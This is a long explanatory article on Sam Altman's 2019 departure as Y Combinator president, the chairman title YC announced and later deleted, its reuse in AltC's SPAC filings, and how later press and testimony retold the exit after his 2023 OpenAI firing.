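# Sam Altman's 2019 exit as Y Combinator president and later accounts of it

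## How Y Combinator changed its president in 2019

Y Combinator (YC) is a startup accelerator in California. Twice a year it takes in a group of young companies, invests a small amount in each in return for shares, and advises the founders for three months. Sam Altman, now chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, was YC's president from 2014 to 2019. On 8 March 2019 YC announced that Altman was giving up the post to spend more time on OpenAI. On 20 May Altman named Geoff Ralston, a YC partner, as the next president.

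Altman's exit from YC drew new interest after OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 and took him back within days. Press reports and books began to describe the YC exit as an earlier firing, which Paul Graham, one of YC's founders, has repeatedly denied. Judging between the two accounts requires some knowledge of how YC worked, who could remove its president, and what those involved said publicly at the time.

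### What YC did and who ran it

Graham and Jessica Livingston, who are married, started YC in 2005 with Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell. The first intake, or "batch", had eleven companies, according to Newcomer's *Y Combinator = Growth*, a 2021 profile of Ralston in a venture capital newsletter. YC's stake in each company has stayed at around 7 percent. By 2019 founders got $150,000 and three months of mentoring, according to Somerville's Reuters report, *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator* (2019). Each batch ended with a Demo Day, when founders presented their companies to investors.

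Many of the companies failed, but the successes were very large. Airbnb was worth $31 billion at the time of Somerville's report, and General Motors had bought the self-driving car company Cruise for $1 billion. In its 8 March post, Y Combinator (2019) put the combined value of its 1,900 companies at about $150 billion. More than 12,000 startups had applied for the winter batch, and YC had funded over 200 of them, a quarter more than the previous summer.

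In May 2019, a YC partner explained how the organisation was run. The president headed the parent organisation, YC Group, and had two chief executives under him. Michael Seibel ran the twice-yearly programme that YC had begun with, and Ali Rowghani ran YC Continuity, a fund that made large investments in growing YC companies. YC also had 18 full-time partners, who mostly chose the startups and worked with them.

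YC had also had a board above its president, at least on paper. *Meet YC's new president*, a 2014 news item that survives as an unsigned repost, describes a nine-person Board of Overseers that Graham and Altman agreed on as part of the handover between them. According to the item, the board was to meet once a year to decide whether YC needed a new president. It quotes Altman as giving the board responsibility for "hiring and firing the YC President".

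Altman named the members of YC's board of overseers some months into his presidency. VentureBeat's *YCombinator's board of overseers plucks top execs from Airbnb, Dropbox, others* lists them as Altman, Livingston and seven founders of YC companies, including Brian Chesky of Airbnb, Drew Houston of Dropbox and the Collison brothers of the payments company Stripe. Graham was not on the list. Altman said in the article that the board was modeled on a university's overseers and should have a "much lighter touch than a board of directors".

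The board still existed in July 2016, when Altman (2016) gave a vacant seat to the former YC partner Harjeet Taggar in *Welcome Dominika, John, Domonique, Ben and Harj!*. Its status by 2019 is unclear. Altman did not mention it when he named his successor, and YC mentioned only the partnership in the paragraph announcing his departure.

### Altman's appointment and his second job

The founders picked Altman themselves. Graham (2014), in *Sam Altman for President*, gave YC's need to grow as the reason for the change. Starting a company was becoming normal, he argued, so there would be many more startups in ten years, and YC would have to grow in proportion to fund them. Graham did not think he was the best person to manage that growth. He and Livingston felt that Altman was the best suited to it of everyone they had met in nine years of running YC.

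They had known Altman for nearly all of that time, since he was one of the founders in the first batch. The card issuer Green Dot bought his company, the location-sharing service Loopt, for $43.4 million in 2012. Graham started trying to recruit him that year and took more than a year to persuade him. Altman had already been a part-time partner since 2011, according to The New Economy's *Sam Altman steps down as president of Y Combinator*. In the announcement, Graham called him "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent". Graham kept his office hours, when founders come for advice, and left Altman to run YC.

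Altman expanded YC in other ways besides making the batches bigger. On 7 October 2015 he launched a nonprofit research laboratory for kinds of innovation that do not suit a startup (Altman, 2015, *YC Research*). According to the fuller text on Y Combinator's blog, he was putting in $10 million of his own to begin with. A week later he introduced the growth fund under Rowghani (Altman, 2015, *YC Continuity*), in the year YC expected to fund its thousandth company. The New Economy puts the fund at $700 million. A free online course called Startup School followed, and then YC China, a separate programme in Beijing under Qi Lu, a former executive at Microsoft and Baidu.

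As Y Combinator expanded, Altman stopped running its core programme, the oldest part of the organisation, directly. An undated post on Y Combinator's blog, written before autumn 2016, divided YC into five groups, each with one person in charge. Paul Buchheit took over the core programme from Altman, who was to divide his time among the three investment programmes and look after YC Research until he could find someone to run it full-time. On 13 September 2016, in *YC Changes*, Altman (2016) made Seibel and Rowghani chief executives and changed his own title from president of YC to president of YC Group. His new job was to start new units, and he expected to add about two more large ones within a couple of years.

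Seibel had been responsible for the accelerator programme for two and a half years before Altman stepped down in 2019. Altman's remaining role was leading the group as a whole, along with whatever part he still played in choosing and advising companies.

Altman's other job, at OpenAI, grew out of the same expansion. OpenAI's founding announcement, published on 11 December as the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015), named Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs of a new nonprofit for AI research. YC Research, Altman, Livingston, Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and several others together committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Blackwell, a YC co-founder, was on the first research team.

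OpenAI began with YC's money and several of YC's people, and in September 2016 Altman still listed OpenAI first among the four groups that YC Research was supporting. How long YC's support lasted is less clear. YC ended its affiliation with YC Research in 2020 and then added a note to Altman's original post saying that the research projects had been operating independently for several years.

### March to May 2019

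YC announced the change on Friday 8 March, in a blog post that was mainly about the record batch, a Demo Day with two stages running in parallel, and a possible move from Mountain View to San Francisco. People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down* quoted the one paragraph about Altman. YC wrote that he would become chairman, wording it later removed from the post, and that he had already passed his operational duties to other partners. It said the change would let him spend more time on OpenAI, and that he would still share responsibility for YC's long-term success with the rest of the partnership. Because YC was "run as a partnership", it said, there would be "no significant operational change".

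Somerville's report for Reuters gave the departure more weight, calling it a pivotal change for the organisation and presenting Altman as the president who had widened its reach and scale over five years. Both accounts can be true. Seibel already ran the accelerator, so the summer batch could go ahead much as before, but Altman had been starting all the new units and was leaving that work.

The press accepted the stated reason for Altman's departure. VentureBeat reported that day that he was leaving to focus on his work as co-chair of OpenAI, which it described as a nonprofit, and that other partners would take on more of YC's daily business. Altman told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that The New Economy repeated, that he would keep helping to shape YC's strategy: "I'll still have a voice at that table." None of these reports suggested that anyone had asked him to leave.

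They also named no successor, and The New Economy noted that YC had not yet indicated whether it would replace Altman at all. That is a little odd for a planned handover, and unlike 2014, when Graham announced his departure and his replacement in the same sentence. But each of YC's two main businesses already had a chief executive, so YC could manage for a while without a new president, and the lack of a named successor is by itself weak evidence about why Altman was leaving.

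The following Monday, 11 March, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and listed Altman as its chief executive. The reason YC had given therefore involved a much bigger job than co-chairing a nonprofit. OpenAI had concluded that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff in the coming years, and that a nonprofit could not raise that much. Investors and employees could make money from the new company up to a fixed limit, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board, on which Altman sat, kept control of the company.

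Most of OpenAI's staff, around 100 people, now worked for the subsidiary. Musk had left the nonprofit's board in February 2018 and had no formal role in the new company. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* noted that the news came days after Altman stepped down as YC's president.

The three-day gap is good evidence that the official reason was real. OpenAI must have been preparing the new structure well before 8 March, since it already had investors and paperwork for them to sign. Running a company that needs billions of dollars is also hard to combine with leading YC. The dates do not show who concluded that Altman could not do both, or how willingly he chose. Nobody raised that question in coverage at the time, and neither YC nor OpenAI said anything that would answer it.

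Ten weeks later, on 20 May, Altman (2019) wrote on YC's blog that he was "delighted" to announce Ralston as its new president. He had known Ralston for almost ten years and had often interviewed applicants with him, and could not remember one major disagreement over whether to fund a company. When Altman took over from Graham, one of the things they discussed most was how to make YC last for a very long time, and he thought Ralston was the best choice to finish that work. He wrote that OpenAI was more exciting and more complex than he had ever imagined, and that he was glad to be able to focus on it more fully. He would remain an adviser to YC and help Ralston settle in.

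The post does not make clear when Altman stopped being president. In March, YC had described his duties as already transferred, and some of the press had treated his presidency as over. In May, Altman wrote that Ralston was "taking over for me as President", as though he had held the office until then. YC does not seem to have named an acting president in between.

YC's leaders spoke warmly of one another in public in May 2019. Seibel thanked Altman for all he had done over five years and confirmed that he would stay on as chief executive of the accelerator. Ralston praised Altman for having big ideas and the ability to carry them out, and said he would continue to rely on him for insight and advice. Colleagues seldom say anything else on such occasions, so these messages are weak evidence about what had happened in private.

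### Ralston's presidency

Ralston was already a YC insider. Ohanian (2012), in *Welcome Geoff*, introduced him as YC's newest partner in January 2012, although later biographies and Altman's count of eight years put his arrival in 2011. He had founded Four11, whose RocketMail service became Yahoo Mail after Yahoo bought the company, and had risen to chief product officer at Yahoo. He then ran the music service Lala until Apple acquired it. He also co-founded Imagine K12, an accelerator for education companies that merged with YC in 2016, according to *Geoff Ralston*, a profile by INSEAD, where he earned his MBA.

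Answering questions about his appointment, Ralston said his immediate priority was to make sure the summer batch, due to start within a couple of weeks, ran smoothly. He would also make sure Qi Lu had everything he needed to launch YC China. Beyond that, he thought he would need some time to figure things out. He had no firm plans to announce about moving the core programme, which would stay in Mountain View for the summer.

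Ralston eventually made YC much larger. More than 400 companies took part in the summer 2021 batch, and he told Newcomer he could imagine a batch of 1,000. Like Altman in 2019, he spoke of building a durable institution, and he said he and YC's founders were "completely aligned" in wanting it to be around in a hundred years. By then Graham and Livingston were living in Britain and, because of the pandemic, were less involved in the batches than before.

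Ralston (2022) announced in *Welcome Home, Garry Tan* on 29 August 2022 that he would leave at the end of the year. Tan had gone through YC as a founder in 2008 and was a partner there for about five years before leaving in 2015 to focus on his own venture fund. This time YC named the successor on the same day it announced the departure, and Tan took over as president and chief executive.

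## The chairman title that was announced and later removed

In its 8 March 2019 post announcing that Altman was giving up the presidency, YC wrote, "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC." People Matters copied the paragraph containing that sentence into its report. The day after YC's post, TechCrunch's *Did Sam Altman make YC better or worse?* (2019) began with the news that Altman was stepping down to become chairman. Altman wrote on Hacker News, YC's discussion site, that he would still be involved.

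YC did not explain what Altman would be chairman of. In an ordinary company, the chairman leads the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. But YC was a partnership, and its Board of Overseers may no longer have existed. YC also gave no starting date, and "transitioning" could mean that Altman already had the job or would get it later. The title could have given him real power over the next president, or it could have been a courtesy.

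By 20 May the plan seems to have lapsed. In the post naming Ralston as president, Altman wrote that he would "of course, remain an advisor to YC" and did not mention a chairmanship. The author note under the post lists him as chief executive of OpenAI and as YC's president from 2014 to 2019, with no current role at YC. A chairman would be unlikely to describe himself as an adviser, especially in a post about who would run the organisation.

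The text of the May post comes from a copy stored in April 2024, and YC could have edited it before then, as it is known to have edited the March post. But the sentence about advising fits naturally in the post, and it would make little sense if Altman were chairman. Most likely YC and Altman had dropped the title, or at least stopped using it, within ten weeks of announcing it.

### How YC edited the announcement

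YC changed the March wording at least twice, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman that the technology blogger John Gruber quoted. YC first replaced the chairman line with "Sam Altman stepped away from any formal position at YC", then later removed that statement too.

The replacement is consistent with what Altman wrote in May, since a person can advise an organisation without holding a position in it. But it differs greatly from the original. In March, YC told its founders and investors that Altman would share responsibility for its long-term success, while the edited version gave him no formal role.

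The April 2024 copy of the post by Y Combinator (2019) does not mention Altman, though the rest of the news is still there. YC had cut the whole paragraph about its president, along with the statements that he had handed over his operational work and would spend more time on OpenAI, which nobody seems to have disputed. If YC had only wanted to correct the title, it could have changed one sentence, as it did the first time.

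It is unclear why YC deleted the whole paragraph. It may have wanted to stop people from citing the post as evidence of a role Altman did not have, or it may have thought that a paragraph about an old staff change no longer belonged there. The deletion also made the episode harder to trace later, because readers of the March post could no longer tell that it had once announced the president's departure.

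The accounts of these edits disagree about dates. The New Yorker passage that Gruber quoted puts the chairman line in a May 2019 post announcing a new president, but coverage from March shows that this is wrong, or at best incomplete. People Matters quoted the line together with YC's remarks about the commute to Mountain View and its split Demo Day, which are all in the March post. TechCrunch wrote on 9 March that the announcement had come "yesterday".

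YC probably didn't use the same line again in May, because Altman wrote the May post in the first person and the line refers to him as "Sam". The New Yorker probably merged the two announcements. The mistake is small, but it changes the order of events. In the magazine's version, YC was still promising Altman the chairmanship when it introduced Ralston. The documents suggest that the promise came first, and that Altman had stopped mentioning it by the time he had a successor.

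Accounts also disagree about how long the chairman line stayed up. The New Yorker reported that YC edited the post a few months after publishing it, while one online commenter remembered the line disappearing within a day or two. A removal that fast would suggest somebody at YC objected as soon as the post appeared. If the line stayed up for months, YC left it on its blog while it chose and introduced a new president, which looks more like neglect or a plan that slowly fell through.

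The surviving evidence is inconclusive. The stored copy shows only that the line had gone by April 2024, five years later, and the reporters who quoted it did so in the first days. A magazine's researched account normally deserves more trust than a commenter's memory, but this magazine appears to have misdated the post. A copy of the page from spring 2019 would settle the question.

Knowing when the title was removed would also help in judging a more serious claim. The Wall Street Journal reported after the November 2023 firing that Altman himself had proposed becoming chairman and had published the announcement pre-emptively, although YC's partners had never agreed to it. If that is right, one would expect a correction within a day or two, and a delay of months would need explaining. The post doesn't show who wrote it, because it appears under Y Combinator's name and uses "we" throughout,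 as an organisation's announcement would whoever drafted it.

### The title in AltC's filings

The title appeared again in 2021, in documents meant for investors. That year Altman and the investment banker Michael Klein founded AltC, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC has no business of its own. It sells shares to the public to fund a merger with a private company, which gets a stock market listing that way. AltC first filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 15 March 2021, seeking to raise up to $1 billion, according to Renaissance Capital (2021), a firm that follows new share offerings. Renaissance Capital described Altman as "Chairman and former President of Y Combinator", two years and a week after YC had announced the title.

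Managers' biographies matter more in a SPAC's filings than in most companies' filings, because a SPAC has no sales or products for investors to study. AltC Acquisition Corp. had not chosen a company to merge with when it sold its shares, so investors were largely betting on the judgment and contacts of the people in charge. In the summary of its prospectus, the document that a company must give to buyers of new shares, AltC said that Altman would lead the team and introduced him as chief executive of OpenAI and "the Chairman of Y Combinator". It expected to look for a target in an industry where its managers' and founders' expertise would give it an advantage. A current chairman of YC would presumably hear about promising companies sooner than a former president would, so the title could have made the offer more attractive.

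In the longer biography reproduced in SPACInsider's *AltC Acquisition Corp*, Altman "currently serves as the Chairman of the board of directors of Y Combinator", as well as of the energy companies Helion and Oklo. YC had only ever called him "Chairman of YC", without mentioning a board of directors. The extra words may have come from applying one description to all three organisations, when it suited Helion and Oklo better.

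At least one of those other chairmanships was real. Altman had chaired Oklo since 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo plans to go public and 'accelerate business plan'*, an article about AltC's later agreement to merge with the company. The false claim would have been easy to miss in the middle of a list that was otherwise at least partly accurate.

The AltC biography also dates Altman's presidency from February 2014 to March 2019. The end date matches YC's first announcement, not the 20 May post, so the drafter may have worked from the March announcement or coverage of it. That would explain the chairman claim without anyone having invented it in 2021. YC removed the line from its blog, either before or after the biography was written, but the line remained in news reports.

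However, someone revised the biography at least once without changing the sentence about YC. In the version on Embarc, another site that carries the biography, Altman was to be an "executive officer" of AltC. In SPACInsider's version, he was to be its chief executive and a director.

Outside descriptions of Altman varied during the sale. In May, Shen (2021) called him only YC's former president in the Fortune newsletter *A Michael Klein and Sam Altman SPAC downsizes*, which reported that AltC had cut its target to about $400 million. In July, Renaissance Capital (2021) called him chairman again in *Klein and Altman's SPAC AltC Acquisition prices upsized $450 million IPO*. The sentence about him is identical to the one Renaissance Capital published in March, so it isn't evidence that anyone had checked the claim since then.

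The cover of AltC Acquisition Corp.'s *Prospectus*, dated 7 July 2021, carries the standard warning that the SEC had not determined whether the document was truthful or complete. The prospectus's statements about Altman, one of AltC's founders, were the company's own and not findings by the SEC.

### The 2024 finding and Altman's reply

In April 2024 the San Francisco Business Times reported that Altman had never been YC's chairman, according to later accounts of its article. AltC removed the title from its website. By then AltC was close to completing its merger with Oklo, and the title had circulated for five years.

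The finding agrees with the rest of the record. Altman did not use the title when he introduced Ralston, YC replaced its original wording with a statement that he had no formal position, and YC listed only his years as president in its author note. The contrary evidence is the original announcement, which was about a change still under way, and AltC's filings, which may have copied that announcement. It is safe to conclude that YC announced the role and that Altman never took it up.

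Altman has said he did not learn until much later that the filing listed him as chairman. This is possible. The biography also named him as a director of four other companies, including Expedia and Reddit, and people with that many positions often have a standard biography that lawyers and assistants copy. The March 2019 end date for his presidency is consistent with such copying.

This is still not a very good answer, because officers and directors ordinarily review what a company is about to tell investors about them. The paragraph about Altman was short, it appeared in the filing of a company he had co-founded, and he knew better than almost anyone whether he chaired YC. Either he read it and let a false statement stand, or he didn't read it and was careless about a document that AltC was using to raise hundreds of millions of dollars, partly on his reputation. No public evidence shows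 which happened.

### The title and the reason for leaving

The removal of the chairman title is weaker evidence that YC forced Altman out than some people think, because whether he would become chairman and whether he could remain president were separate decisions. He could have chosen OpenAI freely, asked for a title at YC to stay connected to it, and found that the partners did not want a chairman. Or the partners could have pushed him out of the presidency, let him announce a grander role to make the exit look better, and then changed their minds. In both cases YC would have published the same line and later deleted it.

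It is also possible that Altman and the partners agreed on the chairmanship in good faith, then realised over the following weeks that he would have no time for it while running OpenAI's new subsidiary, or that YC had little use for the position.

The Wall Street Journal's report, if correct, would rule out that last version, because it says the partners never agreed. It would also count against Altman's candour, since he would have told the public about a job his colleagues had not given him. It would not settle whether he wanted to give up the presidency, because he could have left willingly and still overstated his new role.

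The filings are even less relevant to this question, because AltC wrote them two years after the handover for investors who wanted to know Altman's current positions and had no reason to ask how his YC presidency had ended. The surviving posts and filings by YC, AltC and Altman contain no record of a vote on his presidency, a request that he resign or an offer to let him stay.

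## How the exit was retold after November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They gave no examples of what he had hidden or misstated. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, eventually including Sutskever, threatened to resign, and Altman had his job back within five days.

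In 2019 the press treated Altman's move from YC to OpenAI as routine. When OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, it explained so little that his earlier jobs were an obvious place to look for more information. Over the next two and a half years, two newspapers, a former OpenAI director, a biographer and a magazine all described his exit from YC as less friendly than the 2019 coverage had suggested.

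### The newspapers in 2023

The Washington Post published its article on 22 November, the day Altman returned. Al-Sibai reports in *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* that three people familiar with the matter told the Post that Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to dismiss Altman in person. One of the Post's sources described Altman's management style as "all about prioritizing what's in it for me". This accusation of selfishness differs from the OpenAI board's recent complaint that Altman lacked candour.

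The flight alone does not prove that Graham fired Altman. Graham could have made the trip to dismiss Altman or to talk a friend through a hard choice, and people who were not in the room might describe either conversation as a firing. It is also unclear how strong a claim the Post's sources made. Al-Sibai wrote that Graham "did the sacking", but *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 blog post, reports that the three sources said Altman was "asked to leave", under a headline that began "Sam Altman's been fired before".

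The Wall Street Journal followed in late December with a different emphasis, reporting that Altman's growing commitment to OpenAI had annoyed longtime YC partners, who began to lose faith in him as a leader, and that "the firm's leaders asked him to resign". The partners also reportedly complained that Altman had stopped them from running outside investment funds while keeping his own. Even Peter Thiel, who had backed Altman's fund, did not know for years how Altman had come to leave.

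The Journal had a better source than the Post because Graham spoke to it on the record, although he rejected the word "fired". The Journal interviewed dozens of people, but its article covered Altman's whole career, so few of them may have known anything about YC. It also attributed the initiative to Livingston, whereas the Post had attributed it to Graham. Together, the two reports made it likely that YC's founders had started the conversation about Altman leaving. They did not establish how much choice he had, or whether the partners had lost faith in his honesty or only in his ability to do two jobs.

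### Toner's interview and the 2025 books

Toner resigned from OpenAI's board after Altman's return. In May 2024 she gave her first long interview about his firing from OpenAI, to the podcast The TED AI Show. After describing his conduct there, she said that this was not a new problem for him, that he had been "actually fired" from YC, and that the matter "was hushed up at the time".

Toner, though a former director, was repeating press reports rather than giving a first-hand account. She introduced the claim by referring to "some of the reporting that has come out since November". Her wording was stronger than the Journal's, and the phrase "hushed up" was her own. It fits the friendly announcements of 2019 and Thiel's ignorance, but silence alone does not show that YC had a dismissal to hide.

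*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* calls her claim about YC false. It argues that Graham and Livingston were too rich and powerful to need to protect Altman, and that Toner should have found the Journal article in which Graham objected to "fired". Toner did leave out Graham's objection, so this is a fair complaint about her fact-checking. But the blog post omits the finding he was objecting to. Just before quoting him, the Journal's reporters had written that YC's leaders asked Altman to resign.

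Two books on Altman and OpenAI came out on the same day in 2025: *The Optimist*, by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, and *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers both, summarizes *The Optimist* as saying that Livingston was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much time Altman was spending on OpenAI, and reportedly did not speak to him for years afterwards. The reviewer says Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book, but the review gives no example about YC, so the account of Livingston's feelings should be credited to Hagey alone.

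Hagey's account of Livingston's surprise usefully connects two complaints that the newspapers had left separate. Livingston knew that Altman had a role at OpenAI, which she had helped to fund in 2015. If she was surprised by how much time he spent on it, he had probably not told her clearly, or at all. A dispute about his working hours could therefore have become a dispute about trust. How much weight the account deserves depends on whether Hagey heard it from Livingston herself or from someone describing her feelings.

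Hagey also spoke to a YC partner who defended Altman. The partner called him moral, but also "conflict avoidant, not a great communicator", and said he sometimes moved so fast that he broke trust. If that is right, Altman could have lost his colleagues' confidence without intending to deceive them.

### The New Yorker in 2026

The longest investigation was a New Yorker profile of more than 16,000 words that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in April 2026. YC was a small part of it. The two reporters discussed the article on a podcast, where the announced subjects were possible fraud, safety at OpenAI and national security (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*).

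*Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), by John Gruber of Daring Fireball, quotes Farrow and Marantz's passage on YC in full. Farrow and Marantz wrote that by 2018 several YC partners were so frustrated with Altman's behaviour that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston then "apparently had a frank conversation" with Altman. Afterwards Graham began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice, which Altman denies. According to the reporters, Graham was "unambiguous" in private that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him, and once told YC colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time".

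The newly reported 2018 date is important because it means the partners were unhappy before March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary and Altman's bigger job there became public. OpenAI could still have caused their unhappiness, because Altman was already its co-chair and probably had more to do there after Musk left the board in early 2018.

Farrow and Marantz also described their evidence more fully than the newspapers had, at least judging by secondhand accounts of the newspaper reports. They had spoken to several "Y.C. founders and partners" and seen "contemporaneous materials". Documents from the time would be valuable because nobody writing in 2018 could have been influenced by the 2023 events at OpenAI. But the passage doesn't quote any of them, so readers can't tell whether they record the partners' complaints, Graham's remarks or only some dates. "Founders" could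 mean the people who started YC or people who started companies there, who would usually know much less about its management.

The reporters cautiously summarized this evidence as showing that the parting was "not entirely mutual", a much weaker claim than the private remarks they attributed to Graham. Those remarks reached the magazine through other people, and Graham has since disputed what the remark about lying meant. Daring Fireball praises the reporting as meticulous but finds no conclusive proof in the article on whether Altman is honest.

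### The precedent argument

Most people who retell the YC story are interested in what it implies about OpenAI. Al-Sibai put the section comparing the two departures under the heading "History Repeating", and Toner used YC to show that Altman's problems were old ones. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Altman's colleagues made him leave YC.
2. They did so because they did not trust him.
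3. OpenAI's directors fired him for the same failing.

If all of this is true, two groups of people who worked closely with Altman reached the same conclusion about him several years apart. That would be a reason to have more confidence in the directors' decision than their one-line explanation justified.

Toner extended the argument to Loopt, Altman's first company. The Journal had reported that senior employees there twice urged the board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". That accusation is closer to the complaints about him at OpenAI than anything the newspapers reported about YC. But Loopt's board heard the employees and kept Altman, and the people who described the episode did so anonymously more than ten years later.

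The best-supported claim is that other people initiated Altman's departure from YC. The Post says it was Graham, the Journal says Livingston, and the New Yorker says both. Reporters who relied on sources with partial knowledge would likely differ in this way, and the differences make it less likely that the outlets simply copied one another. No account says Altman decided on his own to leave. It is harder to say whether his colleagues "made" him leave, since the Journal reports that they asked him to resign, while Graham maintains that they only asked him to choose between two jobs.

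Mistrust is less well established as the cause. Partners can lose faith in a president who is rarely there, or resent him for looking after his own investments or making a rule about funds that he does not follow himself, without thinking he is a liar. Only the New Yorker treated dishonesty as the main issue, and its strongest evidence is what other people remembered Graham saying. Hagey's account of Livingston gives this view some support. It is reasonable to think mistrust was part of the problem, but the published evidence does not show that it mattered more than the time Altman was giving to OpenAI.

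At OpenAI, the directors' complaint was clearly about honesty. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported Toner's account that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that displeased him. She also said that he concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board, found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

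The YC and OpenAI episodes match only if the YC partners' main complaint was that Altman was dishonest. If they objected mainly to his absence or self-interest, the two episodes involve different faults, and his exit from YC is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's directors were right.

Another problem is that unhappy colleagues are common, and a reporter who looks for them in a long career will find some. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* argues that a journalist could find five employees at almost any large American company who would anonymously call their chief executive manipulative, though this is a guess. The case from YC is stronger than most, because the people at the top apparently took the complaints seriously enough to act.

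### What OpenAI's directors knew about YC

Sutskever had made the comparison before the press did. Before the firing, he wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors and sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Later in the memo, he wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors".

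Sutskever explained the source of this claim on 1 October 2025, when lawyers questioned him in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had heard it from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer. Sutskever never spoke to Lightcap about it or checked it. In the same part of the memo, he wrote that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "essentially fired" from Stripe. He had also heard this from Murati and had not checked it with Brockman. Asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him.

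The details in the memo differ a lot from the later press accounts. Sutskever wrote that Altman had managed YC badly by "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". He did not list lying among Altman's behaviours at YC. Starting new projects was Altman's job there from 2016. The partners may well have thought he started too many, but that would be a disagreement about strategy.

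The memo complains that Altman pitted people against each other at both Y Combinator and OpenAI. This similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if the accounts came from separate sources, because Murati supplied the Y Combinator account and most of Sutskever's material on OpenAI. She had her own grievances against Altman, which may have led her to retell the Y Combinator story in a way that emphasised the likeness.

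If the other three directors who voted to fire Altman read the memo Sutskever sent them, all four had seen the claim about YC before the vote. There is no sign that it decided anyone's vote. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He gave a similar account at the 2026 trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he said he had thought about his concerns for about a year. In neither account did he give the YC episode as a reason for the decision. Toner's stated reasons were all about OpenAI, and when she mentioned YC she cited the press.

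By 2025 Sutskever regretted relying on what other people told him. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". Nobody seems to have investigated the second-hand account of Altman's exit from YC before the vote.

Sutskever wrote the memo before the firing, so it is still evidence that nobody can have invented the YC story afterwards to justify the board's decision. At least three senior people at OpenAI had already heard some version of the story.

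### How many independent accounts there are

The accounts come from three separate reporting efforts, by the Post, the Journal and the New Yorker, plus the rumour that reached Sutskever. Toner took her account from the press. *The Optimist* may share sources on YC with the Journal, because Hagey worked for the newspaper and had helped to cover the November 2023 firing.

The Post's three sources could easily also be among the New Yorker's "several". Perhaps two dozen people, counting YC's partners, chief executives and founders, could have known directly why Altman left, and fewer would discuss it with a reporter. Because almost all the sources are unnamed, outsiders cannot tell whether they overlap, and it would be a mistake to treat each new article as independent confirmation of the last.

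The trial also did not examine the New Yorker's account of the exit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to bring up the magazine's profile while questioning Altman, but the judge quickly stopped him, Tech Brew reported.

### Lost qualifiers

Later writers have often repeated these accounts without their qualifications. TechStory, summarising Sutskever's deposition, wrote that similar behavioural issues "were cited when Altman left" YC. Sutskever had testified only to a claim that he heard from Murati and never checked. Nobody at YC cited any such issues publicly in 2019.

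In the autumn of 2026, a widely read online encyclopedia's biography of Altman stated that Graham was "unambiguous" that YC had removed Altman because of the partners' mistrust. It cited the New Yorker but left out the words "In private, though", which began the magazine's sentence. Without them, a reader would think Graham had said this publicly, when in public he has said the opposite.

The encyclopedia also changed the Loopt story. Its biography of Altman says Loopt's board tried twice to remove him, but the Journal reported that employees asked for his removal and the board refused. Its article on the November 2023 firing says Toner said Loopt had fired him, but she had said that YC fired him and that Loopt's managers had twice asked the board to fire him.

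## What Graham, Livingston and Altman say happened

Paul Graham first answered the reports in December 2023, in the Wall Street Journal article that said YC's leaders had asked Altman to resign. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," he said, meaning Livingston. He added that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman "agreed immediately".

In the two sentences the Journal printed, Graham disputed only who had spoken to Altman and what to call the conversation. He did not dispute that Livingston had proposed Altman's departure, and if Altman agreed to leave, someone else must have proposed it. Graham also did not say that Altman could have stayed, though the Journal may have printed only part of what he told it.

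In May 2024, the month Toner said YC had fired Altman, Graham posted a longer statement, which Daring Fireball reproduces in full. He wrote that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years. According to Graham, after OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, with Altman as chief executive, YC's founders ("specifically Jessica") told Altman that YC would need a new president if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, and he agreed. Graham wrote that "we didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other", and that the founders would have been just as happy if Altman had offered to find another chief executive for OpenAI and work only on YC.

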